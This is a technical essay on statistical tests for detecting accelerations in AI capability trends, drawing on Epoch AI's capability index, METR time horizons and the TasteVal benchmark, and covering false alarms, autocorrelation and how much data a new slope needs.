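### What Epoch's AIC and BIC figures imply

Epoch AI did not publish an F test. It compared the line and the hinge by AIC and BIC:

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

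The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with the number of parameters. With 17 scores, BIC adds ln(17) = 2.83 for each parameter, while AIC adds 2. Epoch counted two parameters for the line and four for the hinge, so it treated the break date as one ordinary parameter.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

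These figures are enough to calculate the F statistic. The hinge's AIC is 5.2 lower even though its penalty is 4 higher, so its first term must be 9.2 lower. Dividing by 17 gives 0.541, and e^0.541 is about 1.72, the ratio of the two residual sums of squares. With one added slope and 14 degrees of freedom, F = 14 × (1.72 − 1) ≈ 10. Refitting both models to Epoch's published scores gives nearly the same results, a ratio of 1.71 and F = 9.99.

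An F of 10.0 is above Andrews's 5% value of 9.1 and below the 1% value of 12.6. Hansen's statistic multiplies by 17 where F multiplies by 14, and comes to 12.1, almost at the 1% value. The two versions would agree in a large sample, so the gap between them with 17 scores is a good reason not to rely on a large-sample table here. The small-sample limit gives a p-value of at most 0.042, up to six times the 0.007 obtained without accounting for the search over dates. The bend remains significant at the 5% level, but only just, and the calculation assumes independent errors with equal variance.

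AIC and BIC have no built-in false positive rate, but each gives the hinge a lower score than the straight line only when F is above a threshold. For AIC, the first term has to fall by more than 4, which happens when F exceeds 3.7. For BIC, F has to exceed 5.5. The table gives the chance of passing each threshold if the true trend is a straight line and the release dates are the ECI's.

| Rule for reporting a bend | F needed | Chance with a fixed date | Greatest chance after a search |
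|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AIC | 3.7 | 7% | 33% |
| Chow test at 5% | 4.6 | 5% | 23% |
| Lower BIC | 5.5 | 3% | 17% |
| Search-adjusted test at 5% | 9.4 | 0.8% | 5% |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true rates for the two looser rules are probably a few points lower. Even so, an analyst who announces an acceleration whenever AIC favours a hinge will raise many false alarms.

Counting the date as one ordinary parameter is too lenient when testing whether there is a bend. Hansen shows that if there is one, the estimated date behaves like an ordinary parameter in large samples, and Nakajima and Ninomiya's penalty of 2 for a hinge date agrees. But Hansen's result explicitly excludes a straight line, which is the case that determines the false positive rate. For comparison, adding two ordinary columns of random numbers to a straight line would lower the AIC 22% of the time.

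Epoch converted its differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 from AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from BIC, both in favour of the hinge. The conversions inherit the same lenient count. They also compare the hinge with only one alternative, the straight line. Adding the forms with a jump changes the ranking:

| Form | AIC, date counted as one parameter | AIC, jump date counted as three |
|---|---|---|
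| One line | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Hinge | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Line with a jump, any date | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| Two unconnected lines | 37.8 | 41.8 |

Even with the heavier penalty for a jump date, the line with a jump and no change of slope has the lowest AIC. The sup-F approach also doesn't distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Two unconnected lines reach F = 11.2 at their best date, higher than the hinge's F, but their slopes barely differ. A high F is evidence against one unbroken line, but the scores may have jumped without starting to rise faster.

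### Why winning most resamples is not a test

Epoch AI also compared the line and the hinge on 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the frontier scores. The hinge had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. Epoch took this as a sign that the break is fairly robust, but the 90% figure does not mean that the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

A coin-toss example shows why that reading is wrong. Suppose 17 tosses give 11 heads, and someone repeatedly draws 17 results from them with replacement. Heads will be in the majority in 90% of these resamples. Yet the evidence of bias is weak, because a fair coin tossed 17 times gives 11 or more heads 17% of the time. The resamples mostly reproduce the surplus of heads because they are drawn from results that already contain it.

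Epoch's resamples likewise come from scores that already contain the bend, so most of them would show it even if chance had produced it. Their agreement shows that the preference for a hinge does not depend on one or two AI models. To learn how often chance produces such a bend, the analyst has to draw samples from a series without one, as in step 3 above.

Drawing with replacement also favors the more flexible trend model. A resample of 17 contains on average about 11 different AI models, but AIC and BIC treat the repeated scores as independent observations. If a hinge passes close to a score that was drawn three times, that close fit counts three times.

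### A search with a simulated null: TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested for breaks in this way on a new benchmark of experimental research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended machine-learning problem. The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them on one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. The coding agent is the same in every run, so the benchmark separates research decisions from programming skill. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts is the baseline.

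The same runs give two measures. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. A model that reaches the score in half the expert's time has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the expert's counts as 1.

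Jaffe and Sherburn fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each measure for 17 models, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They scanned for a break at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side, fitting two unconnected lines and calculating the Chow F statistic each time. To judge how unusual the largest F was, they generated 3,000 series without a break by resampling the residuals from a single line fitted to all the models, then repeated the scan on each series. They also ran the scan with ECI scores in place of release dates, to see whether taste had begun to rise faster relative to general capability.

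| Measure | Largest F | p-value | Doubling before the break | Doubling after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, by date | 26.5 | below 0.001 | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier, by ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Performance multiplier, by date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months | no break reported |

All three scans peak at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. The evidence is strong for the compute multiplier, as its p-value stays below 0.003 even after being multiplied by three to allow for the three scans. The speed-up also remained when Jaffe and Sherburn forced the two lines to meet, with a later doubling time of 2.5 months.

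For the performance multiplier, F = 7.2 on 2 and 13 degrees of freedom would have given a p-value of 0.008 if an analyst had fixed December 2025 as the break date in advance. Accounting for the search over dates raises the p-value to 0.12. Using Andrews's table would have captured little of this difference. The value to compare with the table is twice F, or 14.4, which is well above the 5% critical value of 11.7 for a search over the middle 70%. With 17 models and a time trend, only the simulation showed that the evidence for a break was weak.

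A p-value of 0.12 doesn't establish that the performance trend was steady, since a test on so few models could easily miss a real but moderate change. The two measures plausibly give different results because scores usually improve more slowly late in a run, so a small lead in the final score can correspond to a large saving of time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 differ only modestly in performance, at 1.01 and 1.14 times the expert's, but their compute multipliers are 0.84 and 2.30. Forecasters have good evidence of a new pace in the compute multiplier, but not in final performance.

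The date is less certain than the break. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the best break date each time. It was the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and the later release of GPT-5.4 in 20%. When the date is allowed to vary, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date at December 2025 narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which is more precise than the data support. When they left out the two newest models, 82% of the draws still showed a significant break, compared with at least 91% under every other variation they tried.

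## Features of the data that can imitate or hide a break

The p-value of 0.042 for the bend in the ECI assumes that the 17 scores are independent, have equally large errors, and share a fixed scale. The real series violates all three assumptions. Some violations make a straight trend look bent, and others hide a real bend.

### Series that contain only records

A frontier series is a running maximum, so it stays level until a model beats every earlier score and then jumps, even if the underlying progress is steady. In the invented example below, developers release one model per quarter and true capability rises by 2 points each time, or 8 points a year. The measured scores contain errors of up to 5 points.

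| Quarter | True capability | Measured score | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 104 | 103 | 107 |
| 3 | 106 | 104 | 107 |
| 4 | 108 | 109 | 109 |
| 5 | 110 | 107 | 109 |
| 6 | 112 | 114 | 114 |
| 7 | 114 | 115 | 115 |

A lucky score in quarter 1 stands as the record for nine months. The record rises by 2 points in the year from quarter 1 to quarter 5, then by 6 points in the next half-year. Its pace seems to jump from 2 to 12 points a year, although the true pace is 8 throughout.

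More frequent releases also raise the record, because the highest of many noisy scores usually has a positive error. If several equally capable models have normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds their true capability by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three models and 1.97 with 25. In Epoch AI's table, three models with release dates came within 5 points of the current record in the year after GPT-4, and about 25 did in 2025. With a typical error of 3 points, that increase in the number of models would add 3.4 points to the record. Over about two years, this is less than 2 points a year, compared with a rise of 7 points a year in the hinge's slope.

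Errors also shrank over the same period, from about 5 points to about 2, judging by the widths of the published intervals. Luck should therefore have added about 4 points to the record in both periods, so the growing number of releases is a poor explanation for the 2024 break.

METR's horizon series is also subject to selection because METR chooses which models to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organization may skip some releases. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because it left out those that had been far from the frontier.

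An analyst can avoid selecting models for lucky scores by using a rule that ignores scores, such as including every flagship release from a fixed list of developers.

### The plateau after GPT-4

The stall after GPT-4 is the plateau that matters most for the ECI's estimated break. These are the gains between selected records in Epoch AI's table:

| Stretch | Length | Gain (points) | Points a year |
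|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher to GPT-4 (December 2021 to March 2023) | 461 days | 21.8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2023 to February 2024) | 352 days | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 3 Pro (February 2024 to November 2025) | 628 days | 27.4 | 16 |

The frontier rose at almost the same pace before and after the stall. On this reading, 2023 was the unusual year, and the 2024 break was a return to the earlier pace.

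But two-thirds of the first stretch's gain came in the first 14 weeks, from the uncertain early scores already described. In the following year, up to GPT-4, the record rose by 7.2 points, close to the hinge's old slope of 8.3 points a year. Without those early scores, the data show no earlier fast pace to which later progress could have returned.

GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133. If its error is independent of Gopher's, the pace between the two models could have been anywhere from about 7 to 35 points a year. The stall after GPT-4 is also uncertain. Claude 3 Opus has an interval from 118 to 131, so by the same calculation it could be anywhere from 10 points below GPT-4 to 13 points above it. These ranges are probably too wide, because models that took many of the same tests share some of their errors.

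METR's original estimates, as tabulated by Epoch AI, support the stall. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. The best model of the next 15 months reached 8.6 minutes, and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes in June 2024. A burst of progress in early 2022 has no comparable support.

Moving the starting point is a simple check on any claim about the pace before a break. Up to Claude 3 Opus, the ECI record rose by 10 points a year measured from Gopher, 4 from GPT-3.5 and less than 1 from GPT-4. Quoting only one of these rates can make the later acceleration look modest or enormous.

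### Older scores are noisier

The intervals narrow sharply over time, from 27 points wide for Gopher to 18 for GPT-4 and 4 for o1. The residuals shrink too. The five records before 2024 account for almost four-fifths of the hinge's residual sum of squares, and their typical residual is 4.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the twelve later records.

An ordinary F test uses a single noise estimate for all the scores, about 3.1 points. This is too small for the early scores, so the test overstates how well they determine the old slope, and too large for the recent ones, which makes a late change harder to detect. *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a survey of the econometric methods by Casini and Perron (2018), reports Hansen's finding that a change in the size of the errors can severely distort the standard tests.

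One way to give noisy scores less weight is to weight each record by the inverse square of its interval's width. With the break kept at 8 April 2024, this gives slopes of about 8 points a year before the break and 14 after it. The speed-up is roughly the same size as without weighting, but the evidence for it is somewhat weaker, with F falling from 10.0 to between 8 and 9. GPT-5 has no interval because its score defines the scale, so the calculation uses one as wide as its neighbours'.

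Casini and Perron also describe tests that let the noise change at a different date from the slope, which suits a series whose measurement improved gradually. But these tests need many observations. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018), which studies bootstrap versions of tests for breaks in series with unequal noise, treats 120 observations as a small sample.

### Errors that persist

A model's deviation from the trend often carries over to its successors. Developers build several releases on one base model, and rivals copy techniques that work. If one record lies above the line, the next probably does too. A simple description is

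deviation = φ × previous deviation + new error

The errors are independent when φ = 0. When φ = 1, every error shifts the series permanently, and the series is a random walk with drift. It rises at a steady average pace but wanders away from any fixed line, with no tendency to return.

Persistent errors come in runs, with several high scores followed by several low ones, and a bend in the trend leaves similar runs around a fitted straight line. The table shows how much this can mislead a Chow test. The figures are for a straight trend, 17 equally spaced scores and a hinge that the analyst fixed in advance at the middle date. Those for φ above zero are approximate.

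| φ | Average share of the scatter removed by the hinge | Typical F | False positive rate at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.9 | Nearly a quarter |
| 1 | 38% | 8.7 | Nearly half |

Searching for the break date increases the risk of finding a false break. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that the estimated break date converges to the true one under very general conditions, but not if the series is a random walk. In a random walk with no break, the search tends to place one near the middle. The ECI's estimated break falls 59% of the way through its time span, so its position is not evidence against the ECI being a random walk with no break.

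Using BIC to choose the number of breaks does not prevent false detections in autocorrelated data. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, proved that BIC selects breaks in a random walk that has none. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) found a similar problem at lower persistence. In simulated series of 500 observations with φ between 0.25 and 0.75, two popular search methods reported too many breaks when they ignored the autocorrelation.

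It is hard to tell how persistent the ECI's errors are, because the estimate depends on which trend is fitted. Neighbouring residuals in the frontier series have a correlation of about 0.47 around a single straight line and about 0.23 around the hinge. The higher figure may reflect real persistence in the errors, or it may come mostly from fitting a straight line to a trend that bends. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the long temperature record for central England, recommends estimating shifts and autocorrelation together for this reason.

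If φ is really 0.5, an F of 10.0 is equivalent to an F of roughly 3.5 with independent errors, far below the search-adjusted threshold of 9.4. The 17 ECI records alone would then be weak evidence for a bend.

Even small differences in the assumed correlation can change the test statistic substantially. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) describes a simulated series in which the estimated correlation was 0.6 from all the data and 0.42 from the second half. The largest test statistic was 3.32 using 0.6 and 4.85 using 0.42. Assuming too little correlation raises false positives, but a real break can inflate the estimated correlation, which makes the break harder to detect.

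Persistence can also hide a break. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) compared a test that models the correlation between successive observations with one that ignores it. Both were set to a 1% false alarm rate. When the correlation was strong, the test that ignored it missed many more real shifts in the average and dated shifts less accurately. Raising the critical value therefore stops the false alarms but does not recover the lost power.

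Casini and Perron describe two tests for a change in trend that remain valid whether or not the errors form a random walk. Perron and Yabu's method estimates φ and treats it as exactly 1 if the estimate is close enough to 1. With 17 scores, any estimate above about 0.76 would be close enough. Harvey and co-authors take a weighted average of two statistics, one calculated from the scores and the other from the changes between successive scores.

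Both rely on large-sample theory. For a series as short as the ECI frontier, it is more transparent to repeat the simulated-null bootstrap with φ set to 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and publish all three p-values. Readers can then see how much persistence would be enough to account for the apparent break.

### When the yardstick changes

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it also moved to different software for running the tests. The horizons of existing models changed considerably:

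| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR changed its tasks and software, its capability estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the pace rose from 3.4 doublings a year to 4.1. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It attributes only a small part of the change to the new software.

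Switching to the new suite made the trend steeper but the apparent break smaller. On the old suite, the horizon doubled every 211 days between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then every 115 days up to Claude Opus 4.5. On the new suite, it doubled every 174 days and then every 113 days. Most of the added steepness fell in the earlier stretch, so the apparent speed-up between the two stretches shrank from 1.8 times to 1.5 times.

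Joining the two suites can also distort the trend. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its long-run trend uses old estimates for those three models and new ones for most of the rest. The new estimates start with GPT-4, whose horizon was revised down by a large amount. If the new tasks would also have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon, the combined series contains an artificial dip at GPT-4 and an exaggerated recovery after it. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR notes that a straight line fits the combined series slightly less well.

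When a test has two versions, evaluators should compare models only within the same version and check whether the break appears in both. They should also run old models on the new version where developers still offer them. Results from the old version remain useful because their disagreement with the new results measures how much a slope depends on the choice of tasks.

METR revised the series again in March 2026, this time to correct a modelling mistake: a penalty in its software had made each model's success curve too shallow. A shallower curve tends to lower the 50% horizon of a weak model and raise that of a strong one, which stretches the series at both ends. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

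A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the end of a two-year series with a doubling time of 89 days, the doubling time would rise to about 93 days. Such a correction would barely change the long-term slope, but a claim that progress sped up in the last few months could depend on it.

### Too few long tasks

The latest time horizons are fragile because they depend on the longest tasks in the suite. METR's new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR measured human times for only five of these tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

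A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. On one of these, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

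A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR's explanation is that the model is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up much of this group. The five tasks account for most of a change of about three-quarters of a doubling, or more than two months of progress at the post-2024 pace.

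Failures on very easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated time horizon. The S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. Because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer duration. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

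Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, which tends to inflate the strongest models' horizons. A rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR stresses that the size of the bias is very uncertain.

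A shared bias in the long estimates could make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose researchers overestimated the length of every task above four hours, so that a six-hour task was recorded as twelve. A model that improved from four hours to six would then seem to have gained 1.6 doublings instead of 0.6. A lead author of the original horizon paper, in notes on its limits for METR, considers errors in task length too small to affect the long-run doubling time much, since the tasks span a factor of about 10,000. The same author accepts that such errors could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

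These problems mostly affect the newest models, which are also the ones that would reveal a new break. An analyst should refit the trend without the last one or two models, then again with those models included but their horizons lowered by 40%. If the break disappears in either case, confirming it will take more data, ideally from longer tasks.

### Whether the scale is arbitrary

A change in slope is meaningful only if equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress, and nobody can check this because there is no independent measure of AI capability.

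The ECI trend bends at a score of about 129, where its slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If each point above 129 counted as 0.54 of a point, the trend would be a straight line and every model would keep its rank. An analyst can remove any bend from any rising trend by rescaling the scores in this way, and the ranking alone cannot show that the original scale is better.

TasteVal's two measures differ in a similar way: the same runs produced a clear break in one and not in the other.

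The even spacing of Epoch AI's scale depends on its S-shaped curve, which is a reasonable convention. Other curves of similar shape could fit many benchmarks about as well, but would space the models differently. The mix of tests has also changed. Many of the harder benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models improved most. If these tests make up more of the index at its upper end, the index may have begun to give more weight to the new models' strengths just as those models appeared.

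People who think the break in Epoch AI's capability scores is real usually cite the 40% speed-up that Epoch found in METR's time horizons, which are based on human working time. This supports their view, because an artifact of how Epoch infers difficulty from scores could not produce a break in METR's series.

But the two series may still share an artefact. METR's shortest tasks come from a separate collection, so the horizon trend could bend where models move from one collection to the other. However, METR reports that dropping the short collection changed the horizons by less than 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling, which makes such a bend less likely.

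A bias towards tasks that a computer can mark is harder to rule out. Developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning, and according to the notes for METR, this makes it hard to build tests that do not overestimate real-world performance. Both series consist largely of such tasks, so their agreement is better evidence that progress has sped up on work a computer can mark than that it has sped up in general.

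In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI also found the acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. The estimated acceleration was 85% for the ECI and 40% for the horizon. If the two scales were related by a straight line, the true percentage increase would be the same on both. Noise could explain the difference, because the ECI's interval runs from 30% to more than threefold.

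The objection matters less for forecasting a deadline. Rescaling removes the break from the past trend but doesn't change the forecast, provided that the forecaster uses the recent pace and that this pace continues. On the original scale, the hypothetical danger level of ECI 185 was two years beyond Gemini 3 Pro at the recent pace. On the rescaled version, the gap is 16.7 points and the slope is 8.3 points per year, which also gives two years.

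## How much data a new slope needs after a break

A forecast based on the recent pace of progress is unreliable soon after a break, because that pace has to be estimated from a handful of models released within a few months. The estimate improves as more models are released, and a forecaster can work out roughly how fast it will improve before any of them appear.

### The error in a slope

Least squares estimates the slope b from the scores y and release dates t as

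b = Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date. Each score counts in proportion to its distance from the middle of the period. Suppose every score misses the true line by an independent error with standard deviation σ. The numerator then has a variance of σ²Σ(t − t̄)². Dividing by the square of the denominator leaves σ²/Σ(t − t̄)², and the square root is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the slope:

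standard error of b = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

If seven models are spaced at equal intervals, their distances from the middle are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 intervals, and the squares of these distances add up to 28. The oldest and newest models account for 18 of the 28, and the middle one adds nothing. Dropping the newest model raises the slope's standard error by 26%, which is a problem because evaluators usually measure the newest model least well.

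If developers release m models a year at even intervals for T years, there are mT models, and their average squared distance from the middle is about T²/12. The sum is then about mT³/12, which gives

standard error of b ≈ σ√(12/m) / T^1.5

Doubling the number of models per year divides the standard error of the slope by 1.4, while doubling the length of the period divides it by 2.8, because a longer period contains more models and also spreads them further apart. To get the same improvement without waiting, a forecaster would need eight times as many models in the original period, and even that would probably not be enough, since errors tend to persist from one model to the next.

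### Telling 15 points a year from 8

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and analysts often aim for 80%. Suppose the old ECI slope is known to be 8 points a year and the new one is really 15. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the old slope if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 8. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true slope has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the limit. The gap of 7 points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error has to fall to 2.5 points a year. Solving for the length of the period gives

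T = (σ√(12/m) / 2.5)^(2/3)

Epoch's frontier series gained 12 records between February 2024 and November 2025, or about seven a year. With m = 7, T is 0.65 years (about 8 months) if σ is 1 point, and 1.32 years (about 16 months) if σ is 2.9 points.

The larger σ is roughly the typical residual around Epoch's hinge over all 17 records. The smaller σ is optimistic, because even the 12 recent records have a typical residual of 1.6 points. A σ of 1.6 points gives a wait of about 11 months.

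The approximation treats releases as a steady flow, but it can be checked by counting individual models. With σ = 1, four models spaced a seventh of a year apart give a standard error of 3.1, and five give 2.2. The fifth arrives seven to nine months after the break, depending on how soon the first one came. With σ = 2.9, nine models are slightly too few and ten are enough, and the tenth arrives after 15 to 17 months. These figures assume the analyst already knows σ from the older scores. Estimating it from the new scores alone would require about one more release.

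The wait for enough data is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the gap between the slopes, so doubling the gap from 7 points to 14 would shorten the wait by only 37%.

### When the old slope and the date are uncertain too

Nobody knows the old slope exactly. The new slope's error then combines with the old one's:

standard error of the difference = √(old² + new²)

Epoch's 90% interval for the old slope, 6 to 11 points a year, corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5. For a combined standard error of 2.5, the new slope's standard error has to fall to 2.0.

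If the old slope's standard error is 2.5 or more, no amount of later data gives 80% power to detect a rise of 7 points. Estimates of the old slope range from 6 to almost 15 points a year depending on the form of line fitted, which suggests that its true uncertainty could be that large. The same problem affects WeirdML, the benchmark that showed no speed-up. Epoch AI cautions that the current version of WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. A real change in its slope could easily have gone undetected.

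If the date of the break is unknown, the wait is even longer, because searching for the date raises the critical value. For a hinge whose date is found by searching, the large-sample critical value is an F of about 6.8, so the change in slope must be 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The table gives the months of data needed for 80% power at seven models a year, using this threshold as a rough guide.

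| What the analyst knows | σ = 1 | σ = 1.6 | σ = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old slope and date both known | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Old slope uncertain, date known | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Old slope and date both uncertain | 12 | 16 | 24 |

If the pace changed in April 2024, detection becomes reliable around August 2025, according to the middle column. The evidence for a bend was still barely significant at the end of 2025, so this estimate is not obviously too pessimistic. Persistent errors would lengthen the wait. With φ = 0.5, the waits in the first row could grow by up to about 40%.

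Misdating the break also distorts the estimated slope. Suppose an analyst fits a line to the latest 12 months of scores, but the pace rose from 8 to 15 only nine months ago. The fitted slope will be about 13.9. If the pace rose six months ago, the slope will be 11.5, halfway between the old pace and the new one. Small dating errors therefore matter little, but Epoch's interval for the breakpoint is 17 months wide, so larger errors are possible.

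One assumption speeds detection up. All the waits above allow the new line to start at any level. If the analyst instead assumes that it starts where the old line ended, and knows that point exactly, every new score is informative about the slope, including the first. The standard error halves:

standard error of b ≈ σ√(3/m) / T^1.5

The wait shrinks by 37%, from 8 months to 5 in the best case and from 16 to 10 in the noisiest.

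But the shorter wait is only safe if scores did not jump at the break. If they jumped by J points and the slope stayed the same, the anchored line will be too steep by about 1.5J/T points a year, where T is the number of years since the break. A 5-point jump would look like a speed-up of 11 points a year after eight months, 7.5 after a year and 5 after 18 months. For the first year, that error is larger than the real gain of 7 points a year in the example. If the starting level is free, a jump does not affect the new slope, which is a good reason to accept the longer wait.

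### Ho and colleagues' detection experiments

Ho and colleagues simulated a speed-up in AI progress to test how soon their method would detect it. The simulated models improve linearly until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then several times as fast. The difficulty of the simulated benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. In the example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores near 0% or 100%.

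The detection program receives only the benchmark scores. It estimates every model's capability from them, concentrates on the frontier models, and fits two segments, estimating the breakpoint as well. It reports an acceleration if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a set threshold.

Ho and colleagues varied the size of the acceleration (twofold, fourfold and eightfold), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that accelerated (25% or all). With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the program detected a doubled pace within two to three months. It detected accelerations 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did.

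Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The slope formula predicts a factor of 4, because the wait grows with the two-thirds power of σ and the noise increased eightfold.

Under the formula, a fourfold pace should take about half as long to detect as a doubled one, and an eightfold pace about a quarter as long. Ho and colleagues were surprised to find hardly any difference. Many of the simulated detections may have crossed the threshold by chance, which would depend more on the noise than on the true slope. Requiring a minimum number of models for a fit could have a similar effect.

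The simulation also made breaks easier to detect than they would be in real data. It generated 60 models a year, or 15 a quarter, although fewer of them set records. The real ECI frontier gains about two records a quarter. The example noise was 0.05 units on the paper's scale, roughly one month of progress at the observed rate of 0.55 units a year. On the ECI, a typical recent residual is 1.6 points, more than two months of progress at the old pace. As printed, the formula for the artificial capabilities adds noise before the break but not after it. If the program does the same, the missing noise made detection easier still.

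The program also detected accelerations in artificial data that had none. Its false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it together with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose one monitoring period in ten contains a real acceleration and the program catches 90% of them. In 100 periods, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be correct.

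On the real scores, the program found the later slope to be 1.95 times the earlier one, below its threshold of 2, so it would not have reported an acceleration. A later slope only 0.015 units a year higher would have changed that result. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser scores from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024.

Neither the near miss nor the lower figure is strong evidence against a break. The bootstrap interval for the similar ratio on the ECI runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so a threshold of 2 is well inside it. The threshold also works poorly for detecting a pace that has exactly doubled, because the estimated ratio would fall below 2 about half the time, however long the analyst waited.

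### Why early alarms are often false

The trade-off between speed and false alarms follows from the slope formula. Consider a simple rule for the ECI: fit a line to the scores since a date fixed in advance, and announce an acceleration if the slope exceeds 11.5 points a year, halfway between 8 and 15. With seven models a year and σ = 1.6, one check has approximately these properties:

| Months of data | Standard error of the slope | False alarm if the pace is still 8 | Detection if the pace is now 15 |
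|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.8 | 42% | 58% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 28% | 72% |
| 9 | 3.2 | 14% | 86% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 5% | 95% |

After three months, the rule is only slightly better than tossing a coin, because estimates of a true slope of 8 overlap almost completely with estimates of a true slope of 15. After twelve months, the two sets of estimates separate and both kinds of error become rare.

Raising the threshold does not help much in the early months, because it reduces false alarms but misses more real breaks. To limit false alarms to 5% after six months, the analyst would have to require a slope of almost 18 points a year. The test would then miss a real rise in the slope to 15 points a year about two-thirds of the time.

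Better measurement reduces both errors at once. Halving σ reduces the standard error as much as having four times as many models a year or a period about 60% longer. Evaluators can reduce σ somewhat, for example by giving each model more tests, but this doesn't remove the differences in quality between one release and the next.

An analyst who repeats the check after every release also has more chances to raise a false alarm than the table allows for. Sequential monitoring addresses this problem.

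### METR's faster trend, from six models to a longer record

METR first suggested a faster trend in March 2025. The time horizons it measured had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but apparently about every four months in 2024 and early 2025. The four-month estimate used six models, and METR had less confidence in it and considered the difference between the two rates hard to distinguish from noise. An earlier exploratory analysis, limited to longer tasks, had found a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024.

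The choice of trend changed the forecast. On the long-run trend, METR's central estimate for when a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was late 2029. On the faster trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

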